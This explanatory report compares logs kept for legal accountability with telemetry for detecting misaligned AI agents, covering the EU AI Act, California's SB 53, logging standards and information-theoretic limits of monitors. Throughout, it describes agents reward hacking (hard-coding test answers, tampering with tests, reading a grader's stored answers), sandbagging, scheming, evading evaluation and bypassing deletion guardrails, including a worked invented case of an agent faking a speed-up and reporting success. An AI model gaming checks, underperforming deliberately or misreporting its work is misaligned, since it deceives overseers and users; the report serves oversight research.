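# Logging AI agents to detect misalignment and logging them for legal accountability

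## Two reasons to record what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a code interpreter, a browser or a database. Companies use agents to edit software, serve customers and draft documents, and an agent may take thousands of steps before a person looks at the result. Logging is the automatic recording of those steps, and the resulting data are called telemetry.

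People read agent logs for two purposes. Auditors, courts and managers want to establish who did what, under whose authority, to which data and with what outcome. An accountability log is a record kept for them, sometimes because a law requires it. Safety researchers want to judge whether an agent was pursuing something other than what its user asked for, and detection telemetry is the data they need to do so. Much of the same material serves both groups, but a log that fully satisfies an auditor can give a safety researcher almost no evidence of what the agent was pursuing.

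### What a log of an agent contains

An episode is one run of an agent on one task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the log of an episode into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, the constraints, the available tools and any standing instructions from the model's provider. Execution is a loop in which the model writes text, calls a tool, receives the tool's output and writes again, until it stops on its own or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. The outputs are the final submission and any grade it receives.

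A transcript is the full ordered text of all this. Where available, it includes the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do. The instructions often come from several parties, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can be difficult.

Ordinary logging software stores the same run in another form. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a documentation page for a widely used open standard, sets out the vocabulary. A span is a unit of work with a start time and an end time. An event is something that happens at a single moment within a span. A trace is a set of spans that share one trace ID, and each span except the first also carries the ID of its parent, so that software can rebuild the hierarchy. For an agent, the outermost span might cover the whole episode, with a child span for reading a file, another for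 editing it and another for running the tests. (A trace in this sense is a different thing from a reasoning trace, despite the name.)

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds standard fields for agents, including the agent's name and version, the model, and the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). The text of the instructions and messages is opt-in, and the document warns that it is likely to contain personal data. A developer can therefore follow the conventions fully and still produce a fully timed trace that doesn't include what the user asked for.

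### Reward hacking, sandbagging and scheming

Three kinds of misbehaviour come up again and again in work on detection.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure of success without doing the task the measure stands for. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) traces it to training, where the reward only partly specifies what the designers want, so training reinforces a trick that earns the reward just as it would a real solution. In software tasks, the reward usually comes from running tests on the agent's code, and known tricks include deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs and exiting early with a success status. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, describes asking OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the grading program for the correct answer, which the grader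 had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the synchronisation that the grader needed to measure the real running time.

Newer models still do this. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) evaluated eight models from 2026 on nine coding problems with defective tests and found reward hacking in 85 of 360 episodes (23.6%). The agent hard-coded answers in 50 of those episodes and tampered with the test files in the other 35. The rate was close to zero on problems with sound tests, so 23.6% would be far too high an estimate for coding work in general.

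Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, typically in a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite an episode in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer wrongly on purpose. The resulting low score looks just like that of a model that knows little physics.

An AI agent schemes when it appears to comply but covertly pursues goals that its developer or user did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares this to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and hides it well. From the outside, this trader looks as lawful as an honest one and more effective. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes coding agents that bypassed guardrails against file deletion in order to finish their tasks, and important files were lost.

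Researchers disagree about what counts as scheming. *SchemeArena* (2026) limits the term to agents that hide what they are doing and also have a long-term goal of protecting themselves or gaining power, which would probably exclude the file-deleting agents. OpenAI, working with the evaluation group Apollo Research, used a proxy for scheming. It counted "covert actions", in which an agent deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. These differences make rates of scheming hard to compare across studies.

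The definitions also differ in what a log must contain for a reviewer to apply them. Gomez defines reward hacking by acts, such as hard-coding an answer or modifying the test files, whatever the agent intended. A reviewer can check for both in the code and the file history. The definitions of sandbagging and scheming include "deliberately" and "covertly", so a reviewer cannot tell from a list of acts alone whether either took place.

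### The question of accountability and the question of detection

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical accountability problem. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later the recipient complains that the email contained confidential details. An investigator has to find out what happened, whether it complied with policy and who or what was responsible.

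Nian and colleagues write a complete finding as a tuple, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, and ν is the verdict, either "comply" or "violate", relative to a stated policy. The responsible party is r, which in practice is often a chain from user to agent to add-on skill to tool to outside service. The last element, σ, is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. A policy check can also be undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant steps recorded, no amount of other data will decide the check. For example, if a rule requires prior approval for a certain tool, nobody can check compliance from a log with no field for approvals, even if the log holds a million entries.

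For legal accountability, a log needs to show what the agent did. Nian and colleagues state that an audit concerns tool calls, file operations, approvals and the like, and does not need every internal state of the model.

Detecting misalignment requires knowing what the agent was trying to do and whether it would do it again in other circumstances. A failed attempt can be as informative as a successful one. In one of METR's tasks, agents often assumed that the answers to a set of contest questions were stored somewhere they could reach, and wrote code to read them, but there were no stored answers. An auditor would find little to record, since the agents obtained nothing and harmed nobody. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking because the habit looked like something the model had learned in training, though it conceded that "cheating" may be the wrong word when there is nothing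 to cheat with.

The two questions also differ in scope. An accountability finding concerns one act and the people connected to it, while a finding about a model's aims is relevant to everything else the same model does.

### One episode, two records

Suppose a developer named Ana asks a coding agent to speed up a function that calculates shipping charges. The project has twelve tests, each pairing an order with the charge the function should return. The agent first tries to make the calculation itself faster but gains little. It then opens the test file, copies the twelve expected charges into a lookup table, and replaces the calculation with that table. The new function returns a flat default charge for any other order. All the tests pass very quickly, and the agent reports success.

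Here is what the two kinds of record might hold, with invented details.

| Accountability entry | Detection record |
|---|---|
| Agent: coding agent, version 2.3, with permission to edit the project | Full instructions: make the function faster and keep its results the same for every order |
| User: Ana, who requested the change | Reasoning: the tests cover only twelve orders, so a table of their answers will pass |
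| File changed: the shipping-charge function | New tests on the delivered code: 0 of 12 passed |
| Tests passed: 12 of 12 | Task rerun with the new tests in place: the agent copied the new answers in 8 of 10 reruns |
| Time: 3 March, 14:07 | Other runs: the same trick in 31 of 400 episodes on other functions |

An auditor who reads the left-hand column concludes that all is in order, because an authorized user requested the change, an agent with permission to edit the file made it, and the tests passed. When a customer complains of a wrong charge a month later, the company can use the entry to trace the error to Ana's request and the edit at 14:07, and can ask whether someone should have reviewed the code.

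A fuller accountability log, like the one Nian and colleagues want, would record the complete arguments of each tool call. Here that means the text of the edit, so anyone who opened the log would see the table of answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists what to look for, such as code that branches on sample inputs or expected strings. But because all twelve tests passed, nobody has much reason to open the log, and the edit alone would not show whether the agent had misunderstood the request or would do the same thing again.

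A safety researcher reading the right-hand column concludes that the agent understood the request, saw that the tests would not catch a fake, and has a habit of exploiting this. Reverting one file is therefore not enough, and the researcher would also recheck other speed-ups by the same model and hide the tests from it from now on. The record does not include who approved the change or whether the agent had permission to make it.

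Each item in the detection record rules out an innocent explanation. The full instructions come first because a lookup table is sometimes good engineering. If Ana's shop only ever received those twelve orders, the agent would have done well. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tuning code to a fixed workload in *PERFOPT-Bench*, a set of tasks in which agents speed up slow programs. Kirgis and colleagues hold that nobody can classify a run as reward hacking without the full set of instructions and constraints.

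The agent's reasoning is evidence of whether it misunderstood its task. Misunderstanding often explained older cases of reward hacking, because those systems had no concept of what their designers intended. It is a poor explanation for o3's behavior. When METR asked the model whether its plan for the graphics-chip task adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

New tests can distinguish a real speed-up from a fake one. *SpecBench* (2026) uses this in its working definition of reward hacking, which is a change that improves the public score without improving a private one. Rerunning the whole task with new tests goes further because it checks the agent's behaviour, not only its code. Other runs help show whether the agent reward-hacked by accident or does so habitually, and on which tasks. METR saw o3 reward-hack in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, but eventually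 in every run of one task from another collection.

Cui and colleagues found something close to Ana's case when they asked seven combinations of model and agent software to speed up twelve programs. A few of the first-round results were implausibly good, including one apparent speed-up of 492.8 times. The researchers read the transcripts and found that agents had synthesised the expected answers or fitted the program to the checking procedure. They discarded one of the audited results and reran the other six under rules that forbade such shortcuts. The remaining speed-ups ranged from 1.0 to 13.1 times. Only one expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and each combination had one run per task, so the study shows that agents take such shortcuts but not how often.

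Requiring a proof of correctness would also catch Ana's lookup table, without investigating the agent's aims. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) cites Dijkstra's observation that tests can show the presence of errors but never their absence, and requires the agent to give a machine-checked proof that the fast function is equivalent to the slow one. This works where someone can state exactly what the result must be, which is possible for a shipping charge and much harder for a customer email or a research summary.

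### Fields that each purpose calls for

| Field | Accountability | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, model and version | Essential | Essential, to group runs of the same model |
| User, permissions and approvals | Essential | Useful |
| Tool calls with arguments and outputs | Essential | Essential |
| Time and order of steps | Essential | Essential |
| Final result, such as tests passed | Essential | Essential, but weak evidence alone |
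| Protection against alteration | Essential | Useful |
| Full instructions | Where a rule depends on them | Essential |
| Reasoning trace | Seldom | Essential where available |
| Internal activations (the model's numerical states) | No | Useful |
| Reruns with one condition changed | No | Essential |
| Comparable records of other episodes | Seldom | Essential |

Several kinds of evidence help show how far one log can serve both purposes. Legal texts and technical standards specify what a record must contain, and theoretical work shows the limits of what anyone can infer from it. Controlled experiments test whether researchers can detect misbehaviour by examining an agent's reasoning and activations, rerunning it, or comparing its runs, often in situations built to provoke misbehaviour. Observations of deployed agents reflect real use more closely, but researchers seldom know whether those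 agents actually misbehaved. Legal and historical comparisons suggest how people behave once a record can be used against them, and engineering studies help estimate what a combined system would cost to run.

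## What laws, standards and logging tools require a record to contain

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote facial recognition. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. A coding agent like Ana's would normally fall outside both lists, so the act would not require anyone to log it.

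The EU AI Act's logging duty does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), EU legislators amended the act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028. The logging duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Under the AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The stated aim is traceability, and the log has to capture events relevant to three purposes:

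- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change after sale that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose
- helping the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) to monitor it after sale, as Article 72 requires
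- helping the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to monitor its operation, as Article 26(5) requires.

Article 12's goal of traceability fits legal accountability, but the first purpose it gives for logging, identifying situations in which a system may present a risk, is close to detecting misalignment. Suppose an agent inside a medical product had learned to pass its safety checks without behaving as the checks were meant to ensure. This would plausibly put patients' health at risk, so a regulator could argue that the provider had to log the events that would reveal it. The provider could reply that Article 12 doesn't name such events, and that logging inputs, outputs and timestamps was enough. Both readings seem defensible, and no court has yet had to choose between them.

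Article 12 prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The log of such a system must at least cover:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

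The last field exists because, outside some policing and border uses, a deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have confirmed it. All four fields would help someone contest a false identification, but they are much less useful for finding missed matches. The minimum covers only inputs that led to a match, so a reviewer can't count the faces that the system should have recognised but didn't. A system that underperformed, through a fault or sandbagging, could leave almost no trace of it in the required record.

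Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions file the logs with the records they already keep under financial services law.

This can divide the record of an agent's episode between two companies. The tool calls may run on the deployer's machines while the model runs on a supplier's, and neither article requires the companies to combine their logs. Six months is also short for some kinds of detection. A researcher who wants to know whether a behavior appeared with a new model version needs the old version's episodes, and a company could lawfully have deleted them.

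Article 72 comes closest to requiring providers to compare many runs. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. They do this to check that the systems still meet the act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A provider could do that thoroughly without examining what goals an agent was pursuing.

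### How the Spanish supervisor reads the duty

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has published a non-binding guide to these duties. The agency plans to update it for the 2026 amendments, but the guide gives a fair idea of what an authority might expect to find.

The procedure starts from the provider's list of risks. For each measure that reduces a risk, the provider decides whether any event needs to be recorded as evidence. If so, the provider defines the record's purpose and fields, how long to keep it and who is responsible for it.

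AESIA then lists nineteen attributes that records commonly contain. Many are familiar from accountability logs, such as a unique identifier, the user's identity and the time of each action. The model's version and configuration, the input data and their source, quality metrics, alerts, and links to other records also help with detecting misalignment. The list doesn't mention reasoning, but it includes outputs together with "any additional information generated by the system", which could easily cover a reasoning trace.

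Some of the worked examples involve more than tracing single acts. For an AI system that helps decide on promotions, the suggested record includes each candidate's profile, the scores, the decision and its justification, as well as an alert for discriminatory patterns, such as frequent promotion of candidates of one gender. Finding such a pattern requires comparing many records, as a safety researcher does to find out whether an agent habitually reward-hacks.

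The record for an insulin delivery system includes the patient's blood glucose before and after each dose, so a reviewer can check the result against a measurement of the patient instead of relying on what the system reports. Ana's log had no equivalent measurement, because its only measure of success was the test suite that the agent had gamed.

The weak point of this approach is that it depends on the provider's list of risks. If the list included "the agent may game its acceptance tests", the provider would have to consider what evidence would show it. A provider that never thought of this risk would design a log without that evidence, and no step in the procedure would catch the omission.

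### Technical standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use. Control AU-3 sets the content of an audit record, which has to establish:

- what type of event occurred
- when it occurred
- where it occurred
- its source
- its outcome
- the identity of the people, programs or objects associated with it.

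An AU-3 record of Ana's episode would closely match the accountability entry in the earlier example, and a reader would learn just as little from it about the lookup table. An optional enhancement lets an organisation specify additional information, so an agency could add full instructions or reasoning traces. Another enhancement, by contrast, limits the personal information in audit records to what a privacy risk assessment has identified as necessary.

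AU-3 predates AI agents. Standards written for AI are coming, and they may matter more in practice than the few lines of Article 12, because companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content, and a European standard, EN 18229-1, will connect it to the act.

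Neither the international standard nor the European one was final on 5 June 2026, when Smith reported that the international text had reached its last draft stage. According to its catalogue entry, the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment and voting on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. That would leave providers of Annex III systems about six months to apply it.

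ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, makes risk the main criterion for choosing what to log. Providers must explain and justify in the technical documentation how they decide which events are relevant. The drafters concede that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

The draft groups the triggers for a log entry into three categories. Triggers from operation include software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes. Triggers from automated monitoring include adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, and model drift (a gradual change in how a model performs). Triggers from human oversight include events such as an operator's intervention.

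VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, describes a clause that requires log entries to contain error codes and messages, severity, system context, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The log should also record how an error was handled, including failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery.

This material is good for diagnosing a system that breaks, but a reward-hacking agent usually runs without errors. In Ana's episode no error occurred, no input was unusual and nobody intervened. The only listed triggers that would clearly have fired are the user's request and its outcome, which was twelve passed tests. A provider could add its own trigger for edits to test files or for code that returns stored answers, and the draft's emphasis on risk would support this, but the provider would have to know the trick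 in advance.

The draft permits much richer records. Logs may contain communication between the AI system and its components, free-form data, annotations that flag anomalies, and snapshots of the system's condition, including "model state". A developer could include reasoning traces, and arguably internal activations, but the draft does not require either.

### When deception becomes a reportable incident

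Beyond the record-keeping requirements above, two American state laws require companies to report incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them involve actual harm:

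- access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights, without authorisation, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

The remaining kind requires no harm. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if, roughly, a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

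Deception that subverts monitoring counts under some conditions, so developers need detection telemetry to meet a legal duty. To decide whether an incident qualifies, a developer needs to know whether the model deceived someone or made a mistake. An accountability log could show what the model did and when. To establish deception, the developer would also want to compare what the model did with what it told its overseers, and with its reasoning where that exists. The developer also needs a field, missing from many logs, that records whether the episode was a test and what the test was meant to elicit.

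What Ana's agent did would fall far outside the definition. It misled a customer about a shipping function, but it did not subvert its developer's monitoring, and nobody's life depended on the result. Nearly all the reward hacking that researchers have documented in coding tasks would also fall far outside the definition.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep any particular log. An incident report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer must file it within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that never looks for deception may never discover any to report. The largest developers do have some reason to look, because they must publish how they manage the risk that a model circumvents oversight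 while the company uses it internally, and it would be hard to describe that process convincingly without any detection telemetry.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader trigger for reporting. It covered a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer could have applied that test without proving deception. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, so deception of the developer should count in New York on similar terms. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, which makes it harder for a developer to wait until an incident comes to light before collecting evidence about a model's aims.

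### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues use their tuple for a complete audit finding, described earlier, to derive five properties that an agent's record must have. Each property corresponds to one element of the tuple.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned |
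| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that a policy check blocked a first email and that the agent retried with different text |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent complied? | A rule requires approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log shows agent B's call but not that agent A delegated the task |
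| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone can change an entry without leaving a sign |

They also define measures for each dimension, separating whether evidence exists from how good it is. Action coverage is the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the fraction of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. If an episode has ten relevant actions that each need eight fields, a log that lists all ten with four of the required fields each has 100% coverage and 50% fidelity. For rules, they measure the share of policies for which an auditor can decide compliance from the record.

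Integrity has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries undetected. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder them. At level 2, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) links each entry to the one before it, so changing one entry breaks the chain. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

An organisation sets a threshold for each of seven such measures, and an execution counts as auditable only if its record meets all of them, so a record with excellent integrity still fails if the chain of responsibility is missing. Nian and colleagues find that, by this standard, none of the earlier work they compare covers all five dimensions, and that integrity and lifecycle coverage are the most neglected. The first result is not very surprising, because they designed the standard themselves, but the neglect of lifecycle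 coverage matters for detecting misalignment as well as for accountability.

In the blocked email example, an auditor needs a record of the blocked attempt to tell a clean action from a retry that got around a policy. A safety researcher wants the same record because an agent that rewords a message until a filter lets it through has revealed something about what it was trying to do. But if a phase is missing from the log, a reader can't tell whether it never happened or happened but wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but they treat the problem as open.

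Auditors can only partly make up for missing logs. In one experiment, each agent in a group left a faint statistical signal in the text it generated. An auditor with the key could attribute about 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent without the usual logs. This helps assign responsibility, but it can't show whether an action complied with policy.

### The disagreement over reasoning

None of the five dimensions requires a reasoning trace. Guidance from an international group of researchers, officials and companies that met in Singapore in May 2026 advises agent developers to log reasoning traces, along with inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. Under this guidance, the traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

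A record of rejected plans would have been useful in Ana's case, because knowing why the agent gave up on a real speed-up would help a reviewer tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate trick. The Singapore group, however, recommends reasoning traces for auditability, so that authorised people can reconstruct decisions afterwards. Its recommendation is not legally binding.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident audit trails, takes the opposite view and leaves out the model's reasoning. It does so because reasoning traces vary between providers and versions, they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and model providers may forbid customers by contract to log them. Its schema attaches eight kinds of information to each event, including the proposed action, the verdict of each policy check, any human approval, the versions of the code involved and the chain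 of delegation.

How much these reasons matter depends on who is logging and why. Variation between providers is a nuisance for an auditor who wants one format for every agent in a company, but it matters less to a researcher who compares many runs of one model. Privacy is a real concern, but instructions and tool arguments often contain the same personal details. The contractual obstacle is probably the strongest reason for a company that rents its model. The model's own developer doesn't face that obstacle, which suggests that developers are better placed than their customers to use reasoning for detection.

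The "intent" field in *Agent Flight Recorder* records the tool name and arguments that the model proposed, but not why it proposed them, so the name could mislead a safety researcher. The field is still useful for detecting misalignment because it preserves actions that an agent proposed and a policy check then refused.

### What logging tools record by default

Most companies will keep whatever their software records by default. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, that excludes the text of instructions and messages. An agent's reasoning may also be missing, and *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, includes among its criteria whether a method records the reasoning that an agent explicitly exposes while it runs.

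Microsoft documents an agent that handles incidents in cloud systems and has an audit log that is on automatically. The log records nine types of event, including tool calls, handoffs between agents, commands, approval decisions and calls to the underlying model. For each tool call, it keeps the tool's name, the full input and the output, so if Ana's agent had been logged this way, the log would contain the text of the lookup table. Every event also includes OpenTelemetry trace and span IDs.

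For a call to the model, the log holds much less: which agent made the call, which model answered, the conversation thread, and the number of tokens in and out. In the documentation's example, 29,828 tokens went in and 871 came out. The log keeps only these counts, not the text, which would have contained the instructions and any reasoning the model wrote. Microsoft promises users that they can see what their agent did, when, and why. The documented fields clearly show what the agent did and when, but a reader has to infer why from the order of the tool calls and the replies the agent sent to the user.

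The record can contain even less when one agent delegates a task to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives an audit schema for such calls that records the caller, the agent called, the task, the permissions granted, the outcome, the duration and any error code. An investigator could use it to follow a chain of delegation across several agents. But if the second agent faked its result and reported success, the entry would look the same as one for work actually done, except perhaps for a shorter duration.

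### Which detection needs the texts cover

The table below sorts the texts by how they treat each thing a safety researcher needs. "Demand" includes advice as well as legal requirements, because only the AI Act and the two state laws directly bind private companies.

| Detection need | Demand | Permit | Ignore or exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls with arguments and results | Nian and colleagues; Singapore group; Microsoft records them by default | AI Act; AU-3; ISO/IEC draft | |
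| Blocked and failed attempts | Nian and colleagues; *Agent Flight Recorder*; ISO/IEC draft, for errors | AI Act; AU-3 | Roitman's schema, beyond an error code |
| Full instructions | Singapore group, as inputs | AI Act; ISO/IEC draft; OpenTelemetry, if switched on | Microsoft's documented fields |
| Reasoning trace | Singapore group | AI Act; AU-3; ISO/IEC draft | *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes it; Nian and colleagues do not require it |
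| Internal activations | None | ISO/IEC draft, arguably, as "model state" | All others |
| Comparison of many episodes | AI Act, Article 72, for performance and compliance | AESIA, through alerts for patterns | AU-3; Roitman's schema |
| Reruns with one condition changed | None | None addresses them | All |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't have their own rows because they don't specify any fields that a record must contain. They give large developers a reason to collect almost everything in the left-hand column, but only for the rare incidents that suggest a catastrophic risk.

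The last row is empty partly because a log alone isn't enough to rerun an agent. Someone also has to restore the files, tools, permissions and outside data that the agent started with, and run the same model. AESIA's list comes closest to making this possible, since it includes the model's version, configuration and input data. But it omits the state of the environment, which often can't be reconstructed afterwards when an agent reads and changes files as it works.

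## Why a record of outcomes cannot reveal what an agent was trying to do

Most records that laws and logging tools call for list an agent's actions and their results. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a reader can learn about the agent's aims from such a record. Sometimes even a careful reader can learn nothing about them.

### When evidence leaves the odds unchanged

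The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), an article on probability in court, gives the rule in a form that compares two hypotheses:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Let M be the hypothesis that an agent was pursuing something other than its task, A the hypothesis that it was doing as asked, and E the record. Then:

P(M | E) / P(A | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | A)] × [P(M) / P(A)]

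The prior odds are the odds that the agent was misaligned, before anyone reads the record. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this record if the agent was misaligned, divided by its probability if the agent was not. Reading the record multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 80 makes the odds 80 times higher and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

In the encyclopedia's example, the prosecutor in a child abuse case shows that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of non-abused children do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the likelihood ratio is one and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

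Ana's record of twelve passed tests is nearly as weak. Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent in twenty games the tests on tasks like hers, and that agents that game the tests pass all twelve 99% of the time, while honest agents do so 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so the probability that her agent gamed the tests rises from 5% to about 5.5%. If the log also contains the text of the edit, a reviewer can see the table of expected answers. Suppose 90% of agents that game the tests leave such a table, and 1% of honest ones do. The probability then rises to about 84%. A full log of actions can therefore be strong evidence even though a log of outcomes is not.

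A log of tool calls is excellent evidence of what an agent did but much weaker evidence of why, because inferring an act's purpose takes a further step. Lawyers who work with DNA similarly distinguish between who left a trace, what that person did, and whether the person is guilty.

### What nobody recorded stays lost

It is tempting to keep a thin log now and hope that better AI will get more out of it later. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits this hope. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to monitors, which are programs, usually AI models, that read telemetry and score it for signs of misbehaviour. If Y is the fact the monitor is meant to establish, X is the full record, and X′ is anything computed from X, then:

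I(Y; X′) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I(Y; X) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A monitor's score is computed from the accountability log, which is a summary of an episode, so the score cannot contain more information about the agent's aims than the log does. When the likelihood ratio is one, both kinds of agent are equally likely to produce a given record, and any score computed from that record is the same for both.

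Better readers help when the information is there but nobody has noticed it, as with the lookup table in Ana's file. An investigator can also collect new evidence, for instance by running new tests on the delivered code. Reasoning text is harder to replace, because a rerun generates new reasoning and does not recover the old. Internal activations are easier, because a developer who keeps the model's weights and the complete text can recompute them later, apart from small numerical differences. Even when reasoning text is available, it may not reveal much. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor's gain in accuracy from reading such text is bounded by the information the text contains about the behaviour in question.

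Collecting more records of the same kind may not help either. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers two agents that behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Every possible test transcript then has the same probability for both agents, so no rule applied to the transcripts can tell them apart better than guessing. In one example, an agent must cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, and a misaligned agent takes the dangerous shortcut only where guardrails are sparse, so it never does so during testing.

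The theorem is close to true by definition because it assumes that two such agents exist, so its practical importance depends on whether real models are like this. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply whenever the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model, but not that they usually do.

A second result in the same paper is more useful for designing a log. An agent can behave differently under test only to the extent that it can tell a test from real use. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any action between the two settings, and I is the information the agent's surroundings give it about which setting it is in, then V ≤ √(2I). With I at 0.02 (in natural units), the probability of any action can differ by at most 20 percentage points between the settings. If the agent can tell for certain which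 setting it is in, the formula sets no limit. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the agent could see, including anything that revealed it was being tested.

### Sandbagging is a difference between two conditions

The amount of sandbagging is a difference between two probabilities:

S = P(correct | no reason to underperform) − P(correct | a reason to underperform)

Each run takes place under only one set of conditions. Suppose a developer tells an agent that models with high chemistry scores will be withdrawn, and the agent then gets a chemistry question wrong. Even a perfect log of that run doesn't contain the answer the agent would have given without the threat, because the log records only what happened.

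Researchers who study sandbagging include this comparison in their definitions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trains some models to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. To count as a sandbagger, a model must score at least 10 percentage points better on some task with the password than without it. *Propensities Please* (2026) tests a model on data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that evaluators will treat high scores as a sign of dangerous capability. With the note, the model sandbagged on 43% of questions. The figure rose to 96% after the model was trained on synthetic documents that taught it that high scores would be penalised.

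Sandbagging requires a difference in performance between conditions, but that difference does not show that the model was trying to underperform. A note about dangerous capabilities might distract a model or make it cautious, and a model trained to respond to a password may underperform without having any goal of its own.

An agent's reasoning in a single run can be good evidence of what it was trying to do, but it is not conclusive. Kirgis and colleagues list a case in which o3 considered underperforming on a capability test and then answered honestly. A reviewer who relied on the plan alone would have misjudged what o3 did. Scores alone are even harder to interpret. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that separates sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from incompetence, but the test needs a series of scores and a model of how a sandbagger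 would behave.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a record rich in evidence runs into trouble when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that 1 episode in 10,000 is misaligned, and that a monitor detects 80% of misaligned episodes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. A second check, which detects 90% and also has a 1% false-alarm rate, then examines every alert. For a million episodes:

| | Real alerts (of 100 misaligned episodes) | False alerts (of 999,900 others) | Share of alerts that are real |
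|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| After the second check | 72 | 100 | 42% |

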